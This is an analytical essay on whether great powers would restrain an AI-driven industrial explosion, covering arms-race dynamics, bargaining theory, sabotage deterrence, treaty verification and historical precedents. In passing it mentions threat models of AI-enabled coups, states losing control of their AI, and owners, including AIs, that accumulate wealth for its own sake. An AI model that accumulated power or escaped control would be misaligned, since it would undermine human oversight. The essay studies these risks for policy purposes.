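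Some state would probably agree to be a haven, but it would also need energy, room, chips and machine tools. The Emirates, for example, would have to import most of the chips and machine tools. The American economy is also more than fifty times the size of the Emirati one. Even if the Emirates doubled their output every year while the United States did not grow, they would need almost six years to catch up, which would give Washington time to notice.

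Great powers could use that time to coerce the haven. The Emirates have needed American licences to buy the most advanced AI chips, and a country that depends on foreign chips can't defy its suppliers for long. Tax havens offer a rough precedent. Swiss law protected the secrecy of bank accounts for most of the twentieth century, but after the United States threatened Swiss banks with prosecution, Switzerland began sharing account information with foreign tax authorities. The precedent also shows that great powers can be patient with havens that serve their own rich citizens and companies. An American firm that couldn't get a permit in Nevada might want to build in Abu Dhabi instead, and the American government might gladly allow it.

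Coercing havens would therefore work if the great powers agreed to make it work. If they were rivals, each would have reason to protect a friendly haven as a way of racing without admitting it. Bans by one or two countries would probably fail because of havens, but the haven argument is much less persuasive against joint action by the states that control the supply of chips. Shulman accepts that an agreement among the great powers could slow growth significantly, and leaves open how likely one is. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the highest possible speed, and thinks even people who love growth might settle for doubling the economy every year rather than every month.

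### Whether losing the race would be fatal

The pressure to race also depends on how bad it would be to lose. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a state a year or more behind in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lose everything. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands, although the two armies were similar in size.

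Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of what one great power could do to another. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear arsenals too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile a rival owns. He concludes that agreements to hold back would be extremely unstable in a close race, because either side could abandon the agreement and race ahead, and a rival that fell months behind might never catch up.

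The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that disarming a nuclear state would require a very complicated operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender would have many ways to spoil it, including decoys and bombs already smuggled into the attacker's cities. Fearon therefore sees no case for panic or for an all-out arms race.

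Fearon's argument is strong for a rival that is two or four times larger, but weaker for one that is a thousand times larger and could try every defence at once. In the example of the two states that double every 12 and 20 months, a lead that large would take 25 years to build, and the slower state could change its mind at any point. The danger is greater if the leader's growth keeps accelerating, as Davidson expects, because the slower state would then have much less warning.

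If governments believed Fearon, they would rate being left behind closer to 0 than to −8, and moderate trust would be enough for restraint. Their beliefs matter more here than who is right, because a state may act on a fear that has no technical basis, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out. If enough officials found Aschenbrenner's essays convincing, the essays could help create the race they describe.

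### Danger at home

A government may also fear what very fast growth would do to its own country. Shulman notes that elections every four or five years would be far too infrequent in an economy that changed so quickly, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today. Parliaments would vote on budgets drafted when the economy was half the size. Millions of people could lose their jobs between elections, and the owners of the new factories could become richer than the state.

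Iran shows how a boom can weaken a ruler. Its oil revenue roughly quadrupled in 1974, and the shah spent the money on factories, weapons and construction. Prices soared, villagers crowded into cities that had no housing for them, and traditional merchants lost ground to people with connections at court. Five years later a revolution overthrew him. Historians give many other reasons for his fall, and South Korea grew quickly for decades without a revolution, so rapid growth puts a regime at risk but is far from certain to bring it down.

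Automation would raise the risk of unrest by putting more people out of work than any earlier boom, but it would also give rulers robot police and soldiers that never refuse an order. A dictator who trusted these machines might care less about unrest than the shah did, while one who distrusted them or the engineers who controlled them would have a strong personal reason to go slowly.

A government might abandon such caution if it faced a foreign threat. To build heavy industry, Stalin took grain from the countryside to feed the cities and pay for imported machines, which contributed to a famine that killed millions. He went ahead because he thought a weak Soviet Union would not last. Danger at home is most likely to slow a government that feels safe from its rivals.

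## When a leading power would hold back by its own choice

A government that feels safe from its rivals can build slowly, but it may not want to. *Unilateral restraint* means that a state uses resources more slowly or less fully than it could, without an agreement that binds its rivals to do the same. Nobody can yet observe this in an automated economy, so the case for expecting it rests on arithmetic, the behaviour of past powers and judgement about what governments want.

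A state may leave a resource alone simply because using it would be unprofitable. In 2017 the US Congress opened the coastal plain of Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, closed since 1980, to oil leasing, but a lease sale in January 2025 drew no bids. Cheap robots could quickly make companies want to drill there, and a government would be showing restraint only if it refused to let them even then.

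Delay is also different from restraint. A state that leaves its coal in the ground until prices rise still plans to burn it, though its neighbours get cleaner air in the meantime.

A state can also move the damage abroad. After floods on the Yangtze killed more than 3,000 people in 1998, China banned logging in most of the natural forests upstream. The forests recovered, but China became the world's largest importer of logs, and some of the felling moved to Russia and South-East Asia. A rich country that banned robot factories at home while its companies built them in a country with looser rules would be doing the same.

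### Spending a lead

Suppose a state is four times as large as its rival and decides to grow at half the rival's rate. By the time the rival has doubled four times, it has grown from 1 to 16. The leader has doubled only twice, from 4 to 16, so the two are level. In general, a lead lasts for log₂(R)/(1 − f) rival doublings, where R is how many times larger the leader is at the start and f is its growth rate as a fraction of the rival's. For a fourfold lead, the formula gives:

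| Leader's growth rate as a share of the rival's | Rival doublings until they are level | If the rival doubles every 26 months | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 4.3 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| Half | 4 | 8.7 years | 4 years | 4 months |
| Three-quarters | 8 | 17 years | 8 years | 8 months |
| Nine-tenths | 20 | 43 years | 20 years | 20 months |

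A state with a large lead would therefore lose it only slowly through mild restraint. If it gave up a tenth of its growth to spare reefs and mountains, it would still be nearly two and a half times as large as its rival after the rival had doubled seven times, when waste heat might already be a serious problem. Halving its growth would shrink the lead much faster, and a government that wanted to stay at least twice as large as its rival could do that only until the rival had doubled twice.

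No great power has a fourfold lead over its nearest rival today. American output is about 1.6 times China's at market exchange rates. If the United States grew at half China's rate, that lead would last for about one and a third doublings of China's output. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's output is already larger.

American models are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US also leads in computing power by about nine to one and considers that lead more important. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction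 of its chips. Slower research would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise end the lead suddenly.

This restraint would apply only to research. Americans would keep deploying AI and could build mines and power stations as fast as ever. The argument also depends on the nine-to-one ratio lasting, and Parrack considers the objection that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down.

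Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown needed to make advanced AI safe. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, they would want the United States to continue as slowly as it could without losing. So even people who want a great deal of restraint would have a state acting alone slow down only as far as its rival's speed allowed.

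A company recently gave up a little of its lead in this way. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei noted that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

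The real sacrifice was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained this position with rough odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. A delay that raised the 80% to 85% would be worthwhile, though, if the chance of losing the lead were below 20%. A government could reason the same way about a slower and safer industrial build-out. But Anthropic's choice is weak evidence of what a great power would do, because a company that falls behind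 loses customers, while a state may fear invasion.

### When people have enough

One reader of Binder's first essay asked who would want so much output if the economy doubled every month, and who would be buying a car every other day. Another reader compared this to landing on an alien planet and building automated factories there, whose growth would not depend on whether the local animals wanted the products. The first reader objected that people were supposed to have kept control. The reply was that the people in control might have arms races, or want to remake the world to suit their ideology or religion, and that neither project has a natural limit. The first reader still thought these were special cases, not a normal extension of today's economy.

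Consumers alone might not want the economy to keep doubling for long. How soon they would have enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more, which economists measure with the *elasticity of marginal utility*. If the elasticity is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so people never have enough. If it is 2, a tenfold rise in consumption brings 90% of the benefit that unlimited growth would bring.

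Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists on the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. At 1.35, a tenfold rise in consumption brings 55% of the possible benefit and a thousandfold rise brings 91%. If a government accepted this figure, ten doublings (about a thousandfold rise) would give its citizens most of what growth could offer. But no one has tested whether these numbers hold for people a thousand times richer than today's.

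Growing wealth might also make people more cautious. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin suggested that after a few doublings people would have much more to lose and would pay for a slower, safer transition. Shulman replied that the same concern for safety would lead others to point out that a rival going faster was frightening.

A few people who always want more wealth could also keep a country's economy growing after everyone else had chosen to stop. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed owners, including AIs, who value accumulating wealth for its own sake in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If such owners started with 1 of a country's 100 units of capital and doubled their holdings every year, while everyone else's stayed constant, after seven years they would have 128 units and everyone else would have 99. A state that wanted to stop growing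 would have to tax or forbid this accumulation, and its leaders might be among the people who wanted more.

Arms spending has no natural limit if a country needs more weapons than its rival to be safe, but sometimes a fixed number is enough. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for over fifty years kept no more than about 300, while the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in 1967. China's leaders judged that a small force could deter an attack if some of it would survive one.

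China has since expanded its arsenal, and by 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads. Many analysts think Chinese planners worried that American missile defences and better sensors had made a small force less safe. A rival's industrial explosion would give them far more reason to worry, since thousands of cheap interceptors and submarine-hunting drones could make a sufficient arsenal inadequate. A state's military demands might therefore stay satisfied only while no nearby power was growing very fast.

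### An economy aimed at sufficiency

Some economists want countries to decide in advance what would be enough. *Post-growth* economists reject rising output as a goal for rich countries and aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI and argue that advanced AI would be much more dangerous in an economy that pursued endless growth, because people would train it to pursue growth too.

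Their alternative is *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They define the target using the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which a society should stay between an inner ring that marks what people need and an outer ring that marks what the planet can bear.

Growth would eventually push a leading power past ecological limits, and more efficient machines would only delay this. O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose legal caps on energy and materials, including limits on data centres. They also want communities to decide democratically how much is enough, which they call collective self-limitation.

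The proposal would give a government a stopping point, which competition for relative gains lacks. It relies partly on the disputed claim that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. In 2023 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that, for most Americans in their data, happiness kept rising with income well past $100,000 a year. But each further gain in happiness required a proportional rise in income, so an extra dollar added less happiness at higher incomes.

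Competition is a harder objection. If a country capped its energy use at ten times today's level, it would reach the cap after a little over three doublings. Three doublings later, a rival without a cap would use eight times as much energy and could have roughly eight times as many factories. O'Neill and colleagues respond to the arms race between technology companies by recommending democratic ownership and non-profit firms, but a publicly owned laboratory can race just as hard against a foreign one. They also propose making AI development international, which other governments would have to accept. They explain well why a secure country might choose to stop, but they give a threatened country little reason to do so.

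### Damage at home and the people who can object

Governments have more reason to hold back when their own people suffer the damage. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a state and does 150 worth of harm. If all the harm falls at home, a government that counts it will refuse the project. If the harm is spread evenly across the world's population, a country with 4% of that population bears only 6 and goes ahead. A leading power is therefore more likely to protect its own rivers than to limit the heat it adds to the planet.

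Unelected leaders can also notice such harm. China's government declared a "war on pollution" in 2014, after years of smog in its largest cities, and fine-particle pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2021. Officials and their children breathed the same air as everyone else, and the government feared protests. A ruler who could move smelters to a distant province or another country would have had less reason to clean them up.

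Some people would protect nature even if its loss never harmed them. Ecuador depends heavily on oil exports, yet in August 2023 about 59% of its voters chose to stop drilling in part of the Yasuní national park. The vote shows that people who are far from rich may give up income to protect a forest most of them will never visit. But a government short of money can easily put off carrying out their wishes. A year after the vote, Ecuador's had only begun closing wells, and it said the job would take until 2029.

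Citizens can enforce a choice to hold back only while their rulers need them or have to obey them, and automation would reduce that need. In the 80,000 Hours episode *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson argues that a tiny group could succeed because it would no longer need other people to take part.

People would also lose the power to strike. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse once machines can do every task people do. Villagers who opposed a mine could no longer threaten to stop working in it. They might still have votes and courts, so whether an automated state left their valley unmined would depend on how well those institutions had survived.

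### Whether democracies would show more restraint

An authoritarian government can overrule the people who object to a new dam. China moved more than a million people to build the Three Gorges Dam. On Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast in January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

An authoritarian state could also hold down consumption to reinvest more of its output. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, and full reinvestment gives Binder's ten-month doubling time, an autocracy that reinvested 60% of its output would double it in about 17 months, while a democracy that reinvested 40% would take 25 months. If the two started with equal output, the autocracy would produce twice as much as the democracy after 50 months, having doubled three times rather than twice.

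Past growth gives only limited support to this idea. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* reports research that found no clear growth penalty for autocracies in general, but did find one for regimes dominated by one person. A ruler who can build without objections gains little by building the wrong things when nobody dares to say so. AI advisers might correct some of those mistakes if the ruler listened to them.

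Evidence on environmental policy suggests that democracies promise more restraint, but it is less clear whether they deliver it. Eric Neumayer found in 2002 that democracies signed more environmental treaties and protected a larger share of their land. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. This is consistent with voters minding damage they can see more than damage spread across the world.

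Democracy probably helps most against severe local damage, because victims can organise, sue and vote. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. The sea lost most of its water, its fishing towns ended up far from the shore, and wind blew salt and pesticides over people nearby, who could not stop the diversion by voting. An elected government might also have diverted some of the water, but it would have found it harder to ignore the fishermen for thirty years.

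Democracies can also build slowly without choosing to. Objectors in the United States have used environmental reviews to delay wind farms and power lines as well as coal mines. A government that wanted to build faster than its courts allowed might change the law once it felt threatened.

### Leads that seemed safe

A leading state will find it easiest to hold back if it believes no rival can reverse its lead. Davidson's work for Forethought gives it little reason to believe this, because a leader would have to try hard to outgrow the rest of the world. A cautious leader might therefore race until it had made its lead permanent, for example by claiming most of the solar system's sunlight, and only then slow down. By then it could have done much of the damage on Earth that restraint was meant to prevent.

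Ming China stopped pursuing its naval lead, although the lead did not disappear quickly. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, some as far as East Africa, with fleets no European state could have matched. It then ended the voyages, which were expensive, brought back more prestige than profit, and were run by eunuchs whom civil officials resented. The Mongols also threatened the northern border, so the court was responding to a more urgent danger as well as holding back.

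No Portuguese ship reached China for eighty years after the last Ming voyage. China lost a war to the British navy in 1842, but four centuries of other decisions came between, so it would be wrong to blame that defeat on the end of the voyages. The Ming could hold back for so long because economies barely grew. If a rival's economy doubled every year while the leader's stood still, the rival could close a thousandfold gap in ten years.

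Japan's Tokugawa rulers limited their country's use of timber. By the mid-1600s builders had stripped many mountainsides of trees, and soil washed into the rivers. In 1666 the shogun's government ordered people to plant seedlings on bare slopes, and over the next century officials restricted logging and villagers learned to grow trees as a crop. Much of the forest recovered. The harm had fallen on Japan's own farmers, and during two centuries of peace the rulers didn't need to cut trees for war. Other countries kept industrializing, however, and in 1853 American warships, two of them steam-powered, arrived to demand that Japan open its ports.

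The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Some Americans favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one. President Harry Truman rejected the idea partly on moral grounds, but the United States also had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. It is hard to know how much of this was restraint and how much was inability.

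American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test came eight weeks later. Meanwhile the United States had been enlarging its arsenal, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. An industrial leader might likewise refuse to attack its rivals while building factories as fast as it could.

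In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons when the country already had nuclear ones, and they worried that an American programme would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union later joined a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme.

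The American decision held anyway, because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A leading power could likewise give up solar farms on the ocean if reactors or desert solar farms supplied enough energy. Giving up industrial growth itself would be much harder, because the power would have no other way to keep pace with a rival that kept growing.

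## Agreements between rivals and what would make them hold

A great power that slows its industry alone will eventually fall behind a rival that keeps growing. If both slow down together, neither falls behind, so a treaty could let them slow down safely. But they would have to keep to it while their relative strength changed, perhaps faster than it ever has between great powers. Game theory helps explain why that is hard, and older treaties show when governments have managed it.

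### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

War destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments still fight. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise today how it will behave then.

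*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both answers to the approach of superintelligence. In its example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war, so the two should divide whatever they disagree about roughly 80 to 20 instead of fighting. That bargain becomes harder to keep when both can see that Strongland's odds are about to change.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power must be to make a state prefer fighting now. Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield, so fighting now is worth an average of 40 a year to each. Next year one state will become strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72 a year from fighting and would accept no less in a settlement.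 That would leave the other state at most 28 a year, so the weakening state does better by fighting now.

The rising state would like to prevent this war. It could give its neighbour the whole 100 in the first year, which is 60 more than the neighbour expects from fighting. But in every later year the neighbour would get 12 less than it expects from fighting, so the extra 60 would cover only five years of losses. A promise to give the neighbour 40 a year for ever would be enough, but both states know that the rising state would gain by breaking it. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 70%, it could claim 56 a year, and there would be peace because the neighbour would keep 44, more than it expects from fighting.

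In general, a patient state in this position fights if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the state fights only if the rise exceeds 25 percentage points.

Nobody in the example is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the weakening state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia was getting stronger. Russia might have liked to promise to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have made a stronger Russia keep that promise. Fearon thinks the fear of a worse peace later made war more likely but did not cause it alone.

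### How much growth would make war tempting

In Powell's example, war makes sense only if power shifts a long way before the states can renegotiate. Suppose, very crudely, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output, and that the states can revise their agreements once a year. They start equal, and only one grows. If it doubles its output within the year, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, which is too small a shift for war. If its output doubles twice, its chance rises to 80%, and the other state should attack before that happens.

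Most plausible differences in growth are smaller than this. If one state doubles every 12 months and its rival every 20, the faster state's chance rises by only about 7 percentage points in the first year. A sudden breakthrough in weapons would be more dangerous than a steady advantage in building factories.

War between nuclear powers would also destroy much more than a fifth of what they were fighting over. An equal rival's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so by Powell's formula a war that destroys a third or more is never worth fighting. This is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear power would start an all-out war over its rival's growth. But it holds only if the rising state also fears the damage from a later war. If the rising state expected a decisive strategic advantage that would let it win without losses, it would have no reason to leave its rival anything,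 and the rival might then fight even if war would destroy almost everything.

A shift of about 2 points could justify a more limited attack, such as an embargo or a cyberattack, that destroyed only 2% of what was at stake. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it describes a war that settles everything, whereas sabotage settles very little. Still, it suggests that states falling behind would turn to embargoes and sabotage long before invasion.

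### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

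*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is appealing because it leads both sides to slow down, whereas in a race each side speeds up while trying to slow its rival. But the paper also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Other critics doubt the threat would work at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several of them, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The 2026 paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and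 Zachary Burdette's group at the low end.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the comparison between a race for AGI and nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the resources spent on the attempt. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 10% chance of success would need a prize above 9,100, and one with a 90% chance would need a prize above only about 120. Fear of retaliation therefore deters a first strike as long as π is low. According to the paper, a state racing for AGI faces no such restraint, because the loser would have no second strike.

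That assumes AGI brings total domination at once. A leader that still had to build its robots and power stations would spend years facing a rival with working nuclear weapons, and ordinary deterrence would continue during that time.

Sabotage would also become less useful as industry grew. If an economy doubles every year, destroying a quarter of it sets it back by five months and destroying half sets it back by a year. A rival would have to keep attacking a leader that had more resources for defence each time. A few large data centres or chip plants are much better targets than ten thousand solar farms. Iran has already attacked such targets, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The threat of sabotage might make a leader negotiate early on, but it could not keep a limit on industry in force for decades.

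### Four phases of a contest over AGI

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines American and Chinese choices in four successive phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation and does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

By Powell's logic, the second phase would be the most dangerous, because the state that was behind could see the shift coming and might still be able to stop it. A deal is easier in the first phase because nobody knows who will win. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe it. A government might then attack too early, on a false alarm, or miss its chance to bargain.

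According to the report, AGI probably would not bring dominance automatically. A state would have to use it to gain wealth, military capability and influence, and some of these efforts might not work or might cost more than the alternatives. If officials believed this, they would expect a smaller shift in power and have less reason to strike.

Stokes recommends that Washington open diplomatic channels on AI with China, but also that it rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The options he wants studied include military strikes on data centres. He also wants American agencies to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each precaution makes sense for a government that expects the worst, but a Chinese planner who read the list would have good reason to hide data centres and draw up a similar list.

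Diplomacy on AI has made a little progress. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings and notes that Chinese and American experts still discuss the risks seriously.

### What could make a promise believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would have reason to doubt such an assurance because the American government would face different temptations once it was far stronger, and because different people might be running it.

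Spending money to show goodwill or making public promises would do little to reassure a rival. A government that secretly planned to dominate would willingly spend as much as a sincere one, because it would gain even more from avoiding an early attack. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

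Escrow looks somewhat better. A state would deposit assets with a third party, get them back if it kept the agreement and lose them if it didn't. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominating others, and economic growth would soon make any fixed sum trivial. A trillion dollars is about 3% of American output today, but it would be about 0.1% after output had doubled five times. The deposit would therefore need to be a fixed share of the economy, such as one in every ten new power stations.

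Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. A rival would have to be sure that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere and that the restricted ones wouldn't help design an unrestricted successor. Even a system that refused to design weapons could help with research that others turned into weapons.

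Fearon describes an older remedy that does not rely on trust. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain too, so that they had less reason to attack it. An industrial leader could do the same. If a state doubles its output twice in a year while its rival stands still, it has 4 units to the rival's 1, and war becomes tempting. If it then transfers one unit's worth of working factories to the rival, it has 3 and the rival has 2. Its chance of winning is then 60%, too small a rise to justify war in Powell's example, and it is still three times as rich as when it started.

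Rapid growth makes it far easier for the leading country to compensate its rival than it was for European kings to compensate theirs. The leading country would have to hand over things that produce power, on the rival's own soil, because it could stop a yearly payment at any time. This would be very hard politically, because a president would have to explain to voters why a third of the country's new industry was going to its main adversary.

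Rivals may not need complete reassurance, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Rivals might also expect to catch up later. A government with such doubts needs only to think that peace is a slightly better bet than war, and a few imperfect measures together might be enough.

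### What a treaty would limit and how anyone would check

A treaty on resource use would need to cap the energy each state uses or the heat it releases, and name places where nobody may build. It would also have to divide resources that nobody owns yet and compensate states that gave up more than others.

Energy is the easiest of these to check. Satellite images show the size of a solar farm, as in Bolinger and Bolinger's study. Reactors release heat into a river, the sea or the air, and American Landsat satellites already map surface temperature in squares 100 metres across. Underground factories would also have to release their heat.

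Small errors in measurement would do little harm. If economies doubled every year, a state that exceeded its energy cap by 10% without inspectors detecting it would gain about seven weeks of growth. A larger problem is that limiting a state's energy use does not limit how powerful it becomes. A state could use the same electricity to make drones instead of aluminium, or get twice as much computing from each watt.

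Protected areas would be simple to monitor on land, since a mine or a road through a forest shows up within days. At sea, ships can switch off their tracking signals, but satellite radar can still detect them. A 2024 study of radar images by Fernando Paolo and colleagues found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. A solar farm, unlike a ship, could not leave before a patrol arrived.

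A state promised compensation, such as factories, could check for itself whether it had arrived. Agreements on how to share new resources would be harder to enforce, especially in space, where states might easily detect a violation but be unable to reverse it.

Limits on physical industry would be much easier to verify than limits on AI, because a trained model fits on a few portable drives and inspectors can't prove that a state has no secret copy. But running millions of copies takes warehouses of chips and a great deal of electricity, so an energy inspector who found an unexplained gigawatt of heat might also have found a hidden data centre. Limits on industry would therefore make some limits on AI easier to verify too.

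### Whether the rivals would keep to it

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the great powers could agree to a significant slowdown if they first found ways to limit the fear of a sudden military advantage. He thinks they should make the deal before anyone knows who will win, and set up verification and enforcement at the same time. Tracking AI chips, for example, would require years of treaty negotiations and practical preparation. If governments waited until AI was improving several times faster than today, they would be negotiating in what he calls a "mad scramble".

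*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, gives reasons to expect an agreement between rivals over AGI to fail. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt, because countries gain less from cheating as fish stocks fall and can punish cheats when they meet again each season. According to the post, AGI has no such remedy, because using it depletes nothing, the first to build it may win permanently, and outsiders can't tell whether a rival is ahead or its safety programme is failing.

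The post suggests that states might hold back because racing may be worth less than it seems. A state that rushes could lose control of its AI and share in the disaster. Carlsmith illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if both go slowly. If the rival will rush anyway, rushing yourself lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. But if the rival is willing to wait, rushing raises the risk by 40 points, so waiting can be best even without a treaty.

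The numbers are illustrative, and the argument works only for governments that believe them. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless of what others do. Fearon considered it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to coordinate in a true stag hunt, since they could talk to each other. His view is too optimistic when each side also suspects the other of wanting to dominate.

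The blog post's argument is much weaker for industry than for AI. Land and the planet's capacity to shed heat do run out, polluted rivers are visible, and building an automated economy takes years, which gives rivals many chances to respond. But the damage may appear only after one state has a large lead. Suppose again that one state doubles every 12 months and the other every 20. By the time the faster one uses a hundred times as much energy as it did at the start, when waste heat could become a serious problem, it is more than six times as large as its rival. It might see the damage clearly and still prefer to keep its advantage.

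### What earlier agreements achieved

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It froze the territorial claims of seven of them, banned military bases and let the parties inspect one another's stations at any time. In 1988 its members adopted a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France turned against it. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998, banned mining altogether, and nobody has mined the continent. The ban has no expiry date, though people often claim it ends in 2048. From that year a member can demand a review, but lifting the ban would still require broad agreement and binding rules for mining.

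The protocol's members gave up almost nothing by signing it in 1991, because nobody could have made a profit mining through kilometres of ice. Cheap robots could make such mining profitable. If industry began doubling every year in 2040, it would be more than 250 times larger by the first possible review in 2048.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had more to overcome, because the chemicals destroying the ozone layer were in refrigerators and spray cans everywhere. But a few companies made most of them and could switch to substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

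The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Independent measurement exposed the cheating, but only after about five years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow more than thirtyfold in that time.

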